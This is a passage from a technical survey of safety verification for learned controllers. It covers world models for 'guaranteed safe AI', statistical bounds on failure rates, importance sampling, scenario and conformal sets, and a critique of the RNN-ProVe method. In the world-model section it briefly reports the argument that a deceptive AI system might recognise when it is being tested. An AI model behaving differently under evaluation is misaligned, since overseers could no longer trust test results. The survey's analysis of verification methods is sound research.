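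In a synthetic test where an agent had to reach a waypoint, the guaranteed probability of success was 3.6 per cent with tiles 1 unit wide and 99.98 per cent with tiles half as wide. With the smaller tiles, however, the confidence that the model covered the environment was only about 0.41. That figure is a median over all tiles, which Peper and colleagues prefer to the minimum because tiles with few data points make the minimum very low. A run may still pass through those tiles.

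*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) samples the starting states but covers every value of the generator's latents, so its statistical confidence applies only to the starting states.

### World models for general AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending such proofs from controllers to AI systems in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" combines a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violation. They argue that tests can't provide this assurance, because conditions change after deployment and a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested.

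They rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models written by people |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
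| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may be impossible for systems that deal with people, the economy or ecosystems. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells. For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the safety property to hold in every case. This treats people like a bounded disturbance and has the same drawback, which is that engineers can prove less when the model allows more behaviour.

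The main objection is that the world is too complex, and in places too chaotic, for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this objection and give three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, with the guarantee weakened to match. The guarantee then remains correct, but if errors grow by 10 per cent per step, it will be very weak after a long run.

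They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models are possible. However, a proof needs an error bound for everything that might happen, while a planner needs good predictions only for the course of action it chooses and can correct mistakes along the way. People may also be unable to audit the system's own model.

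Finally, they reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model down, because other people can then criticise it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice the assumption that matters. The racing car's laser model was explicit and only a few lines long, but only real drives showed how often reflections would cause a crash.

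Prashant and Easwaran's objection about scale concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, but it applies even more strongly to a model of society. Delgrange accepts that fixed models fail in open environments and proposes that agents learn verifiable models and keep correcting them. A "foundation world model" would be a reusable model made of parts that verifiers can analyse, each with an estimate of its error. When the agent encountered something new, a language model would write a candidate model as a program for a model checker such as PRISM. The checker would look for violations of the specification, the language model would revise the program, and the agent would act on the result and collect new observations. Where the estimated error was too large, as on the warehouse shortcut, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified.

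This is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange lists several obstacles. The generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow, and errors in the model or the specification may grow from one round to the next. Current estimates of model error are conservative, and many assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, neither of which an agent has in new surroundings. The model checker can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but observations from the warehouse are needed to check whether the program describes it accurately.

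## Estimating the failure rate from sampled runs

A tester without a trustworthy transition model can run the agent many times and count its failures. The count gives an upper bound on the violation rate, which is the probability that a run breaks the property. The bound holds at a given confidence level and only for the distribution that produced the runs. If the runs come from a simulator, the simulator's errors also affect the bound.

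### From a count to a bound

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances, and a property that every finished run either satisfies or breaks.
2. Choose the number of runs, N, and the accepted chance of a wrong bound, β.
3. Draw N starting states and disturbance sequences independently, run the agent on each and count the failures, k.
4. Report the largest violation rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least β.

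*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) calls the last step binomial tail inversion. The reported rate is lower than the true one with probability at most β.

A policy with violation rate p completes N independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/N, so 3,000 clean runs put the rate below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Three failures in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.26 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the procedure, not this particular policy, so if many teams ran such tests, at most 5 per cent would report a bound below their policy's true rate.

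Hoeffding's inequality is a more general tool. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, then

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²).

It also works for averages of other bounded quantities, such as a reward between 0 and 1. When failures are rare, it requires far more runs than necessary because it doesn't account for how little the failure count varies at low rates.

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean runs, exact calculation | Clean runs, Hoeffding |
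|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| one in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car maker for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test its cars over at least that distance to show that they are good enough.

Researchers call this kind of testing statistical model checking when the runs come from an executable probabilistic model. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the formulas that statistical model checking tools use. To estimate a probability to within ±0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs at most 9,701.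 Some tools use the textbook interval p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N) or a related one, which can miss the true probability more often than its stated confidence allows. After a test without failures, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never fails. The paper found that five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default, as did only two of the ten that accept a target precision.

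Stopping rules cause many of these errors. Suppose a team retrains its policy after every failed test and then runs a new test of 3,000 runs, but the true violation rate stays at 0.1 per cent. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding no failure, so the chance of at least one clean result in 20 tests is 64 per cent. The team can keep the total chance of error at 5 per cent by allowing 2.5 per cent for the first test, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on. The first test then needs about 3,700 clean runs, and each later test needs about 700 more than the last.

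Automated tools make the same mistake. Many algorithms for decision processes with unknown probabilities sample some transitions, compute confidence intervals, and sample more if the intervals are too wide. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that most published versions use the full β again in every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs. They replace the intervals with confidence sequences, which hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the algorithm can stop at any time. Their tool needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

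### What a clean test can miss

Suppose the running example starts uniformly in [−1, 1] and the property is that x is below 0.2495 after two steps. The policy halves a positive state at each step, so every start from 0.998 to 1 fails, which is 0.1 per cent of all starts. A test of 1,000 runs misses all of these starts with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and a test of 3,000 runs with probability 5 per cent. A sound verifier with the right model can't miss such failures, however rare they are.

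The violation rate also changes with the distribution of starts. If real starts lie 0.01 higher than the tester assumed, between −0.99 and 1.01, the share of failing starts rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) calculates how much a sampling guarantee weakens under such a shift. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other (0.01 here). The tester still has to justify an upper limit on that distance. A proof for all starts in [−1, 1.01] would cover both distributions without such a limit.

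A region can cover a large share of every variable's range and still have little probability. In a 12-dimensional box, the part where every variable is in the upper half of its range takes up 1/4,096 of the volume. A test of 1,000 uniformly sampled starts has a 78 per cent chance of including no starts from that part.

### Large networks and many state variables

The bound depends only on N, k and β, so the system can have any number of state variables, the dynamics can be nonlinear, and the policy can be a network of any size or architecture. Uesato and colleagues, for instance, tested an agent that keeps a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom standing. *Deep statistical model checking*, described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), works in the same way. The network chooses the actions in an executable model of the environment,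 and nobody has to analyse the network's weights.

This independence from dimension applies to the probability of failure but not to the shape of the reachable set. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many runs it takes to find the whole set to within a distance r. An estimate that leaves out a thin spike of the set misses very little probability, but the tip of the spike may be far from every point in the estimate and may be where the collisions happen.

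Liu and colleagues prove that the necessary number of runs grows roughly as (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, T is the horizon and L is a limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart. If the starting set has the volume of a ball of radius 1, LT is 1, and the estimate must be within 0.05 everywhere with 95 per cent confidence, their lower bound is about 850 runs for two variables and about 460 million for six. This worst-case bound applies to every estimator that uses independent samples. In tests on a simulated robot arm, choosing the starting states cleverly reduced the number of runs, but it still grew with dimension.

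### Searching for rare failures

Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Methods for the first two tasks search for a failing run, which would refute the property. If they find no failing run, they give no bound on the violation rate, because they select runs that look dangerous instead of drawing them from the fixed distribution.

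Uesato and colleagues train a second network to predict from the starting state whether the agent will fail. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data. Their humanoid agent, trained for only 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000. They therefore train the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. To search for a failure, they draw many starting states, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 episodes, where random testing needed 110,000, and a crash of a simulated racing car after 5, where random testing needed 1,000. The method depends on the final agent failing in situations similar to those in which its earlier versions failed.

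*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. It trains an adversary that controls the disturbances, such as the movements of another aircraft. The adversary earns reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances to do so. Likely disturbances matter because almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves at the last moment, and such a crash reveals little about the car's policy. The adversary needs control of the simulator's random number generator but not access to the simulator's state.

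Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, and reported the near-collisions they found to the developers. A variant of the method runs a new system alongside an older one and looks for encounters in which only the new one fails. Lee and colleagues note that such searches scale to much larger systems than formal verification does but generally cannot prove that no failure exists.

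#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate from a targeted search. The tester samples dangerous starting states more often than they would normally occur, then weights each failure to compensate. The weight is the starting state's density under the original distribution divided by its density under the distribution the tester sampled from.

In the running example, suppose half of the runs start anywhere in [−1, 1] and the other half start in [0.9, 1]. The share of failing runs rises from 0.1 to 1.05 per cent, so 1,000 runs contain about ten failures. Weighting each failure by about 0.095 brings the average back to 0.1 per cent.

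The estimate can be badly wrong if the new distribution rarely produces some of the failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case like the following. A disturbance has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if it is above 4 or below −3. The true failure rate is about 0.138 per cent, mostly from values below −3. A tester who knows only about the failures above 4 samples from a normal distribution centred at 4. The estimate will almost certainly be about 0.003 per cent, which is about 44 times too low.

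This estimate is still unbiased, so it would be right on average over infinitely many tests. About one sample in 780 billion falls below −3, with a weight of at least 480 million. No realistic test contains such a sample, and the spread of the other weights looks ordinary. Uesato and colleagues' estimates are also unbiased as long as their predictor never returns a value too close to 0, but unbiasedness alone doesn't bound the error of a single test.

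Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain a valid bound by always drawing a fixed share of the runs from the original distribution. If that share is 1 − α, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Weighted failures don't follow a binomial distribution, so the tester has to replace step 4 of the basic procedure with an empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least 1 − β, the violation rate is at most

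Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average weighted failure (counting 0 for a safe run) and V is the sample variance.

This bound holds even if the search was in the wrong place, but it isn't always tighter than the bound from plain sampling. In the running example, W is 2, and a typical test of 1,000 runs would give a bound of about 1.9 per cent, while plain sampling with one failure in 1,000 runs gives about 0.5 per cent. Importance sampling does better here only after several hundred thousand runs, because the last term falls as 1/N while the error of plain sampling falls as 1/√N.

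Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a quadrotor that had 12 state variables and had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and β set to one in a million, they got a bound of 1.38 per cent, while plain sampling gave 1.43 per cent. The true rate was about 1.37 per cent.

Arief and colleagues fix the method differently, by training a classifier to enclose all dangerous disturbances in a larger set. They then estimate the probability of that set, which is an upper bound on the failure rate. The classifier misses no failures if danger is monotone, meaning that increasing any component of a failing disturbance never makes the system safe. The example with failures on both sides does not meet this condition unless the tester treats each side separately.

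Importance sampling is harder for long runs because each step involves new random events, and the best way to change their probabilities depends on the current state. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) learn a sampling distribution that changes with the state. On four systems, this gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

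### Sets that contain most runs

An alternative to counting failures of a given property is to fit a set to the sampled end states and bound the probability that a new run ends outside it. If the set doesn't touch the forbidden region, the same bound applies to the probability of ending there. Researchers call such guarantees "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high confidence, the sample was representative and the set covers most runs. The three usual methods all require independent runs from one distribution.

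The holdout method fits the set to some runs and tests it on fresh ones, as in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025). The test uses the counting procedure above, counting a run as a failure if it ends outside the set. If 1,000 fresh runs all end inside, then at 95 per cent confidence, at most about 0.3 per cent of new runs end outside, however the set was chosen.

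Scenario optimization uses the same runs for fitting and for the guarantee. It finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all N end states. The fitting problem must be convex. If the shape has d adjustable parameters, the probability ε of ending outside satisfies the guarantee when

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

A separate test with d − 1 failures would give the same bound. This is because a few extreme samples determine the set, at most one for each parameter, and those samples can't count as evidence that the set is large enough. An interval has two parameters, its ends, so 1,000 runs give a bound of about 0.5 per cent. A box in six dimensions has twelve parameters, and the bound rises to about 1.8 per cent. The tester may also discard k outliers to get a smaller set, but this raises the bound.

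Conformal prediction starts with a fixed family of nested sets, such as balls of increasing radius, and uses fresh runs to choose the size. For 95 per cent coverage with 999 runs, it finds the smallest ball that contains each run's end point and takes the 950th smallest of these radii. A new run then ends inside the chosen ball with probability at least 95 per cent, averaged over all the samples of 999 runs the tester might have drawn. Coverage for the sample actually drawn can be lower, and the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it is at least about 93.8 per cent.

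Dietrich and colleagues compare the three methods and show that conformal prediction and scenario optimization can produce identical sets with parallel guarantees. They also warn against choosing the conformal error rate to match the number of runs observed outside a set, as an earlier comparison did, because the rate has to be fixed in advance. Covering every possible count requires splitting β among the counts, which makes the bound looser than the holdout bound on the same data.

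#### Generating scenarios where safety is uncertain

Prashant and Easwaran use a scenario bound both to assess a policy and to decide what to train it on next. They first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image of the environment into a short vector and can generate images from such vectors. They then fit two linear functions in the space of these vectors, one marking a strict safe region and the other marking a looser region that contains it. The agent then trains further from starting states that lead into the part of the looser region outside the strict one.

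They tested two standard simulated tasks, a cart that balances a pole and a four-legged robot called Ant, using 1,000 runs and an accepted error of 0.001. The table gives their lower and upper figures for the violation rate. The last column shows the result of continuing training for just as long with the original algorithm.

| Task | Before | After training in the gap | After ordinary training |
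|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| Cart and pole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

The closest competitor, which trains against adversarial disturbances, had violation rates of 9 to 24 per cent on Ant and 10 to 19 per cent on the cart. Focusing training on uncertain states therefore seems to help, although a violation rate of 10 per cent would be far too high for most safety-critical uses.

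The figures are less reliable than the comparison. Prashant and Easwaran calculate them from an incorrect simplification of the scenario theorem. With no violations and one fitted parameter, the simplified version gives a bound of zero for any number of runs, while the theorem gives about 0.7 per cent for their settings. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the violation rate, so it doesn't justify the lower figure in each pair. They also assume that training and deployment runs follow the same distribution.

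### Why samples cannot prove eventual arrival

Each run shows whether a property with a fixed horizon held in that run. A run may not settle a property without one, such as "the agent eventually reaches its goal", because an agent that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive later. A ranking supermartingale, whose expected value falls at every step before the goal, can prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Akshay and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn or check a ranking supermartingale from samples alone if the number of samples depends only on the number of states and actions and the accepted chance of error.

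Their example is the three-state system from the section on random transitions, except that the step from q₁ to the goal q₂ now has an unknown probability ε instead of 0.01.

Consider an algorithm that has to check the candidate certificate V(q₀) = 2, V(q₁) = 1, V(q₂) = 0. If ε is positive, the candidate is valid, since its expected value falls from 1 to 1 − ε at q₁. If ε is 0, the system stays at q₁ forever and no certificate exists. Until a sample shows the step from q₁ to q₂, both cases produce the same data. The probability that N samples from q₁ all stay there is (1 − ε)ᴺ, and pushing it below 5 per cent requires

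N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 this is about 300 samples, and for ε = 10⁻⁶ about 3 million. The system has three states in both cases, so a sample budget based only on its size will be too small once ε is small enough.

Akshay and colleagues use the same system to argue that an algorithm can't learn a certificate, because it can't produce a correct one before it has seen the rare step. This isn't quite right under their definition, because the values 2, 1 and 0 are correct for every positive ε and an algorithm could guess them. Using two systems instead of one fixes the argument. Each has states a and b and a goal, and every move has probability ε, with the state otherwise staying the same. In the first system, a leads to b and b leads to the goal, so a certificate needs V(a) > V(b). In the second, b leads to a and a leads to the goal, so a certificate needs V(b) > V(a). An algorithm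 that starts at a sees only a until the first rare step, and no guess is correct for both systems.

Kueffner and colleagues describe the same obstacle to estimating the probability of eventually reaching a given state. A coin tossed forever eventually lands heads with probability 1 if it can land heads at all, and with probability 0 otherwise. No finite series of tails can show which probability is correct.

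#### A known lower bound on probabilities

The obstacle disappears if the tester knows a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If p_min is 0.01 and a transition hasn't appeared in 300 samples from a state, it probably doesn't exist. Akshay and colleagues then learn a certificate as follows.

1. Estimate all transition probabilities from samples. Let η be the sum of all the errors.
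2. Compute the expected number of steps to the goal from each state of the estimated model, and use it as V. Let B be its largest value.
3. Accept V if η is certain, or certain enough, to be below 1/B.

In the estimated model, V falls by 1 per step on average. The errors can change its expected next value by at most Bη, so in the true system V still falls by at least 1 − Bη on average. In the three-state system with ε = 0.01, B is 101. An error in ε changes the probabilities of both possible next states, so it counts twice in η. The bound therefore guarantees that V falls only if the estimate of 0.01 is off by less than about 0.005.

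In the worst case, the number of samples is polynomial in 2D(2/p_min)ᴰ, where D is the largest number of steps that any state needs to reach the goal by its shortest path. For p_min = 0.01, this expression equals 160,000 when D is 2 and 3.2 trillion when D is 5. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this growth. The tester also has to justify p_min, and can't do so from samples. An assumption such as "no gust is rarer than one in a thousand" is already a partial model of the environment.

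Their experiments test how conservative the condition η < 1/B is. For seven small systems, they computed V on a model, changed the model's probabilities slightly and treated the changed version as the true system. V remained a valid certificate in all seven cases, but the condition held in only four. It failed by the widest margin in a system with 100 states, where one rare transition raised B to 10,667. The condition then required η to be below 0.0001, but η was 0.01.

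These tests involved no sampling, and the changes were not the worst possible. The total change was between 0.01 and 0.02. In the three-state system, a change of 0.02 can remove the step to the goal, and then no certificate exists.

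## Model-based and sampling-based verification compared

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue that explicit transition models are a poor basis for verifying recurrent policies. They propose a sampling method, RNN-ProVe, that needs no such model. They criticise work by Akintunde and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, among others.

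### The case against explicit models

Critics of model-based verification mainly object that complex environments rarely come with a known transition rule. They also say that existing methods don't scale to several agents or many dimensions, and often report only "safe" or "unsafe", although policies may differ greatly in how often they fail. They object to enclosing the hidden state in a box as well, because the box contains states that no history could produce.

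Suppose one hidden unit is 1 after a left turn and 0 after a right turn, and another unit does the reverse. The only possible memory states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a box around them also contains (1, 1). If the policy chooses a forbidden action at (1, 1), the verifier will report a failure that can't happen.

The missing model is a real obstacle, as the racing car's reflections and the camera studies showed. The claim about scale is too strong. Hosseini and colleagues verified teams of two and four recurrent agents in 2025, though the running time grew steeply with the horizon. Marzari and Marchesini don't cite this work. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) also uses a written model for several agents, which take turns in a game with random events. Verdicts aren't always binary either, since Carr and colleagues calculate a probability of success.

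Marzari and Marchesini also misdescribe a paper by Everett and colleagues that they criticize. They list it among methods for recurrent policies and describe it as backward analysis with deterministic transitions. Its policies are feed-forward, and its main method runs forward from the starting set and allows bounded noise in both the motion and the sensors. Only a short section on backward analysis assumes no noise. Marzari and Marchesini are correct to object that the dynamics must be known.

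### Why exact counting is hard

A further argument comes from complexity theory. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) count the inputs in a given region that lead a network to a forbidden output. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimals to make the count finite. Dividing the count by the total number of inputs in the region gives a violation rate for single decisions.

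1. Ask an ordinary network verifier whether the region contains a violating input. If not, the count is zero.
2. Ask whether it contains a safe input. If not, every input in the region counts.
3. If it contains both, cut the region in half and repeat for each half.

In their small example, two inputs between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimals, give 10,201 combinations, of which 8,951 (87.7 per cent) violate the property.

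The number of pieces can grow very quickly. Deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete, and counting all violations is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. The proof of #P-completeness uses a known way to turn a logical formula into a network. Each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast method for counting violations would also count satisfying assignments quickly. Marzari and Marchesini extend this to recurrent policies by fixing the observation and treating the hidden state as the input.

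For larger networks, CountingProVe, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, computes a lower bound on the violation rate. It samples some violations, splits the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and continues with one side chosen at random. After s splits, the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. The method measures the violating part of this piece as a share of the original region and multiplies that share by 2ˢ. This estimate is right on average, because each side is chosen with probability ½ and its result is doubled, so the expected value is the sum of both sides. A non-negative estimate exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^(−β), so the method divides the estimate by 2^β. It then takes the smallest result from t attempts, which is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 1 and seven attempts, that probability is less than 1 per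 cent.

Counting violations exactly is hard, which is a good reason to estimate the violation rate instead of computing it. It is a weaker reason to give up on proofs, because a safety proof only has to show that there are no violations. Deciding whether any exist is also hard in the worst case, but solvers have done it for particular recurrent agents over ten steps.

### How RNN-ProVe works

RNN-ProVe estimates how often a recurrent policy would choose a forbidden action in a given situation, depending on what it remembers.

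1. During training, record the environment's state and the policy's hidden state together at each step.
2. Train a classifier, a second neural network, to predict whether a given hidden state can occur in a given environment state. Marzari and Marchesini call such hidden states feasible.
3. Choose an environment state to check, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle. Draw many hidden states at random from the whole range of possible values, and keep those that the classifier accepts.
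4. Give the policy the observation for that state together with each accepted hidden state, and count how often it chooses the forbidden action.

The method needs no transition rule, but it needs access to the environment's state during training, which a simulator usually provides. It also needs a wide variety of training histories. Marzari and Marchesini rely on the exploration built into reinforcement learning to produce them, so the recorded histories include mistakes and detours.

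They tested it on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and sees only the neighbouring cells. About a fifth of the cells contain obstacles, which the agent must not move into. In the second, two agents must push a box together, and failing to push when in position counts as a violation. The policies use gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent layer, with 4 to 32 hidden units.

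The baseline adapts *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), which calculates how much noise a recurrent classifier can tolerate before its answer might change. *POPQORN* extends linear bounds like those of CROWN to the gates inside GRUs and similar layers. The adapted version uses RNN-ProVe's classifier but computes the violating volume without sampling. A third method samples hidden states without any filter.

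| Task | Hidden units | Baseline | Unfiltered sampling | RNN-ProVe | Stated error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% in 0.027 s | 1.0 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% in 0.021 s | 1.05 |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% in 0.022 s | 2.61 |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | not run | not run | 1.18% in 0.018 s | 1.76 |
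| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | not run | not run | 1.73% in 0.048 s | 2.12 |

The figures for RNN-ProVe come from a million candidate hidden states per test, at 99 per cent confidence. Without the filter, the estimate is 17 times as high on the smallest grid and 6 times as high on the largest, because most random hidden states are unlike any the policy produces.

On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also run the baseline with an exact feasibility test, which gave 1.44 per cent. This is good evidence that the classifier is accurate on that grid. On the 8 × 8 grid, the baseline and RNN-ProVe share a learned classifier, so their agreement shows only that the sampling was accurate.

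The experiments show that exact volume computation is slow, but they don't compare RNN-ProVe with closed-loop proofs. They didn't include the methods of Akintunde and colleagues or Everett and colleagues. The method of Akintunde and colleagues would have needed changes to handle these policies, because its encoding requires ReLUs and the policies use GRUs, which have smooth activation functions. The times of a few hundredths of a second also can't include recording the data or training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes over the data.

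### What the guarantee covers

Let H be the range from which RNN-ProVe draws hidden states, and Γ the set of feasible hidden states that lead to the forbidden action. Let p̂ be the share of accepted hidden states that lead to it. The theorem of Marzari and Marchesini asserts that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − Vol(Γ)/Vol(H)| ≤ ε.

The method divides by the number of accepted states, while the theorem divides by the volume of the whole range. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 110,293 of a million candidates, or 11 per cent, and 13.37 per cent of those violated the property. If the classifier is right, Γ therefore fills about 1.5 per cent of the range. The reported 13.37 per cent is 11.9 percentage points higher, although ε is only 1.05.

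One could repair the statement by comparing p̂ with the share of the feasible set that violates the property, but the classifier's errors would then matter more. If it misclassifies 1 per cent of all candidates and accepts 11 per cent, up to an eleventh of the accepted states could be infeasible. A corrected bound would have to allow for these errors.

The classifier's error rate may also not hold for the candidates, because it was measured on held-out recorded data and the candidates are drawn uniformly from H. A classifier that is 99.99 per cent accurate on recorded data can be much less accurate on random points unlike that data. The paper describes how feasible examples were collected but not how infeasible ones were chosen, which makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret.

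Feasibility is hard to define by volume. In these tasks, the observations and actions come from finite sets, and each history produces one hidden state. The hidden states that can occur are therefore isolated points with no volume, and a uniform draw will almost never hit one. The classifier accepts regions around such points, so it tests whether a state is similar to a recorded memory rather than whether it can occur. The guarantee would need to define how similar a state must be to count as feasible.

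Even a correct share of the volume would not be a failure probability, because a region that fills 13 per cent of the feasible volume might occur in half of all runs or in none. In the grid task, the start and the goal are fixed and the moves appear to be deterministic. If the obstacles also stay in place and the trained agent always takes its highest-rated action, only one run is possible, and a single simulation shows whether it ends in a collision. The violation rates describe what the agent would do after histories that don't occur in this run.

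The rates can still be useful. Marzari and Marchesini interpret them as a measure of how well a policy copes with unusual histories, such as those that noise might cause. Their map of the 8 × 8 grid shows the cells near obstacles where the choice of action depends most on memory. A developer could use this map to decide where to train the agent further.

The check also covers only one decision at a time. This matters less in a grid than for a car or an aircraft, because moving into an obstacle is an immediate collision. Bounding the risk of a whole run would still require adding up the risks of its decisions. Crossing the 16 × 16 grid takes at least 30 moves, so a real failure probability of 1 per cent per move would allow a risk of up to 30 per cent for a 30-move crossing.

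For teams, the method reports the worst agent's violation rate. But the team fails if any agent fails, so its rate can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. If two agents each fail in 1.7 per cent of cases, the team fails in between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent.

#### Sample sizes and rare violations

Marzari and Marchesini illustrate the cost with a target error of 5 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. The classifier's observed error takes up 1 point, and they allow 2 points each for uncertainty about that error and for sampling. With δ split equally, Hoeffding's inequality requires

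ln(2/0.0005)/(2 × 0.02²) = ln(4,000)/0.0008 ≈ 10,368

samples for each part. The paper prints ln(2,000), which would give about 9,500, but its final figure of 10,362 is nearly right. These must be accepted hidden states, so at the acceptance rates in the grid tests the method would have to draw 80,000 to 95,000 candidates.

More samples can't reduce the error below the classifier's own error rate. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64 per cent of the held-out data, which accounts for most of the stated error of 2.61 points. Marzari and Marchesini report a violation rate below 1 per cent under their guarantee, but adding the error to their estimate of 0.79 per cent allows a rate of up to 3.4 per cent. They acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples and that the method currently handles only discrete states, actions and observations.

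### What published comparisons measure

Marzari and Marchesini also worked with Bartocci on the 2026 survey introduced at the start. They classify methods by whether they give a formal or a probabilistic guarantee, whether they cover single decisions or whole runs, and how strong the guarantee is. They also note whether a tool can accept a trained policy with little preparation.

Only three entries in the survey's table of methods cover several steps. The table lists the finite-controller method of Carr and colleagues as one for single decisions, although it computes the probability that a whole run satisfies a temporal formula. The survey describes the work of Everett and colleagues correctly when it discusses closed loops but later places it among methods for recurrent policies, a mistake that also appears in the RNN-ProVe paper.

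Each of the survey's benchmarks checks whether sensor noise can change a single decision by a policy trained on a task such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Tools that use linear bounds ran large numbers of these checks faster than exact solvers did. Marzari and colleagues recommend exact solvers for finding concrete failures, and linear bounds or probabilistic methods for repeatedly checking many states.

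They also compare tools that try to find every input on which the agent takes a forbidden action. Coverage below is the share of those inputs that a tool found.

| Tool | Coverage, VerticalCAS | Time | Coverage, aircraft rejoining a formation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 6,352 s | not reported | not reported |
| PREMAP (linear bounds) | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 78.7% | 656 s |
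| ε-ProVe (sampling) | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe (sampling) | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

The sampling tools had approximation errors of 0.02 to 0.3 per cent in these tests, and PREMAP had none. For someone deciding where to retrain a policy, finding 90 per cent of the unsafe set in under a second may be more useful than finding all of it in two hours, but a safety proof must account for the whole set.

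Marzari and colleagues report that no standard benchmarks exist for verifying whole runs, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal properties. The closed-loop competition described earlier provides 12 common problems, but they have few state variables, and at least one controller was trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. There is still no shared test in which closed-loop proof, probabilistic model checking and sampling are all applied to the same trained agent.

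*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris et al., 2026) compares the scalability and expressiveness of methods for training and verifying robot policies.

### The methods side by side

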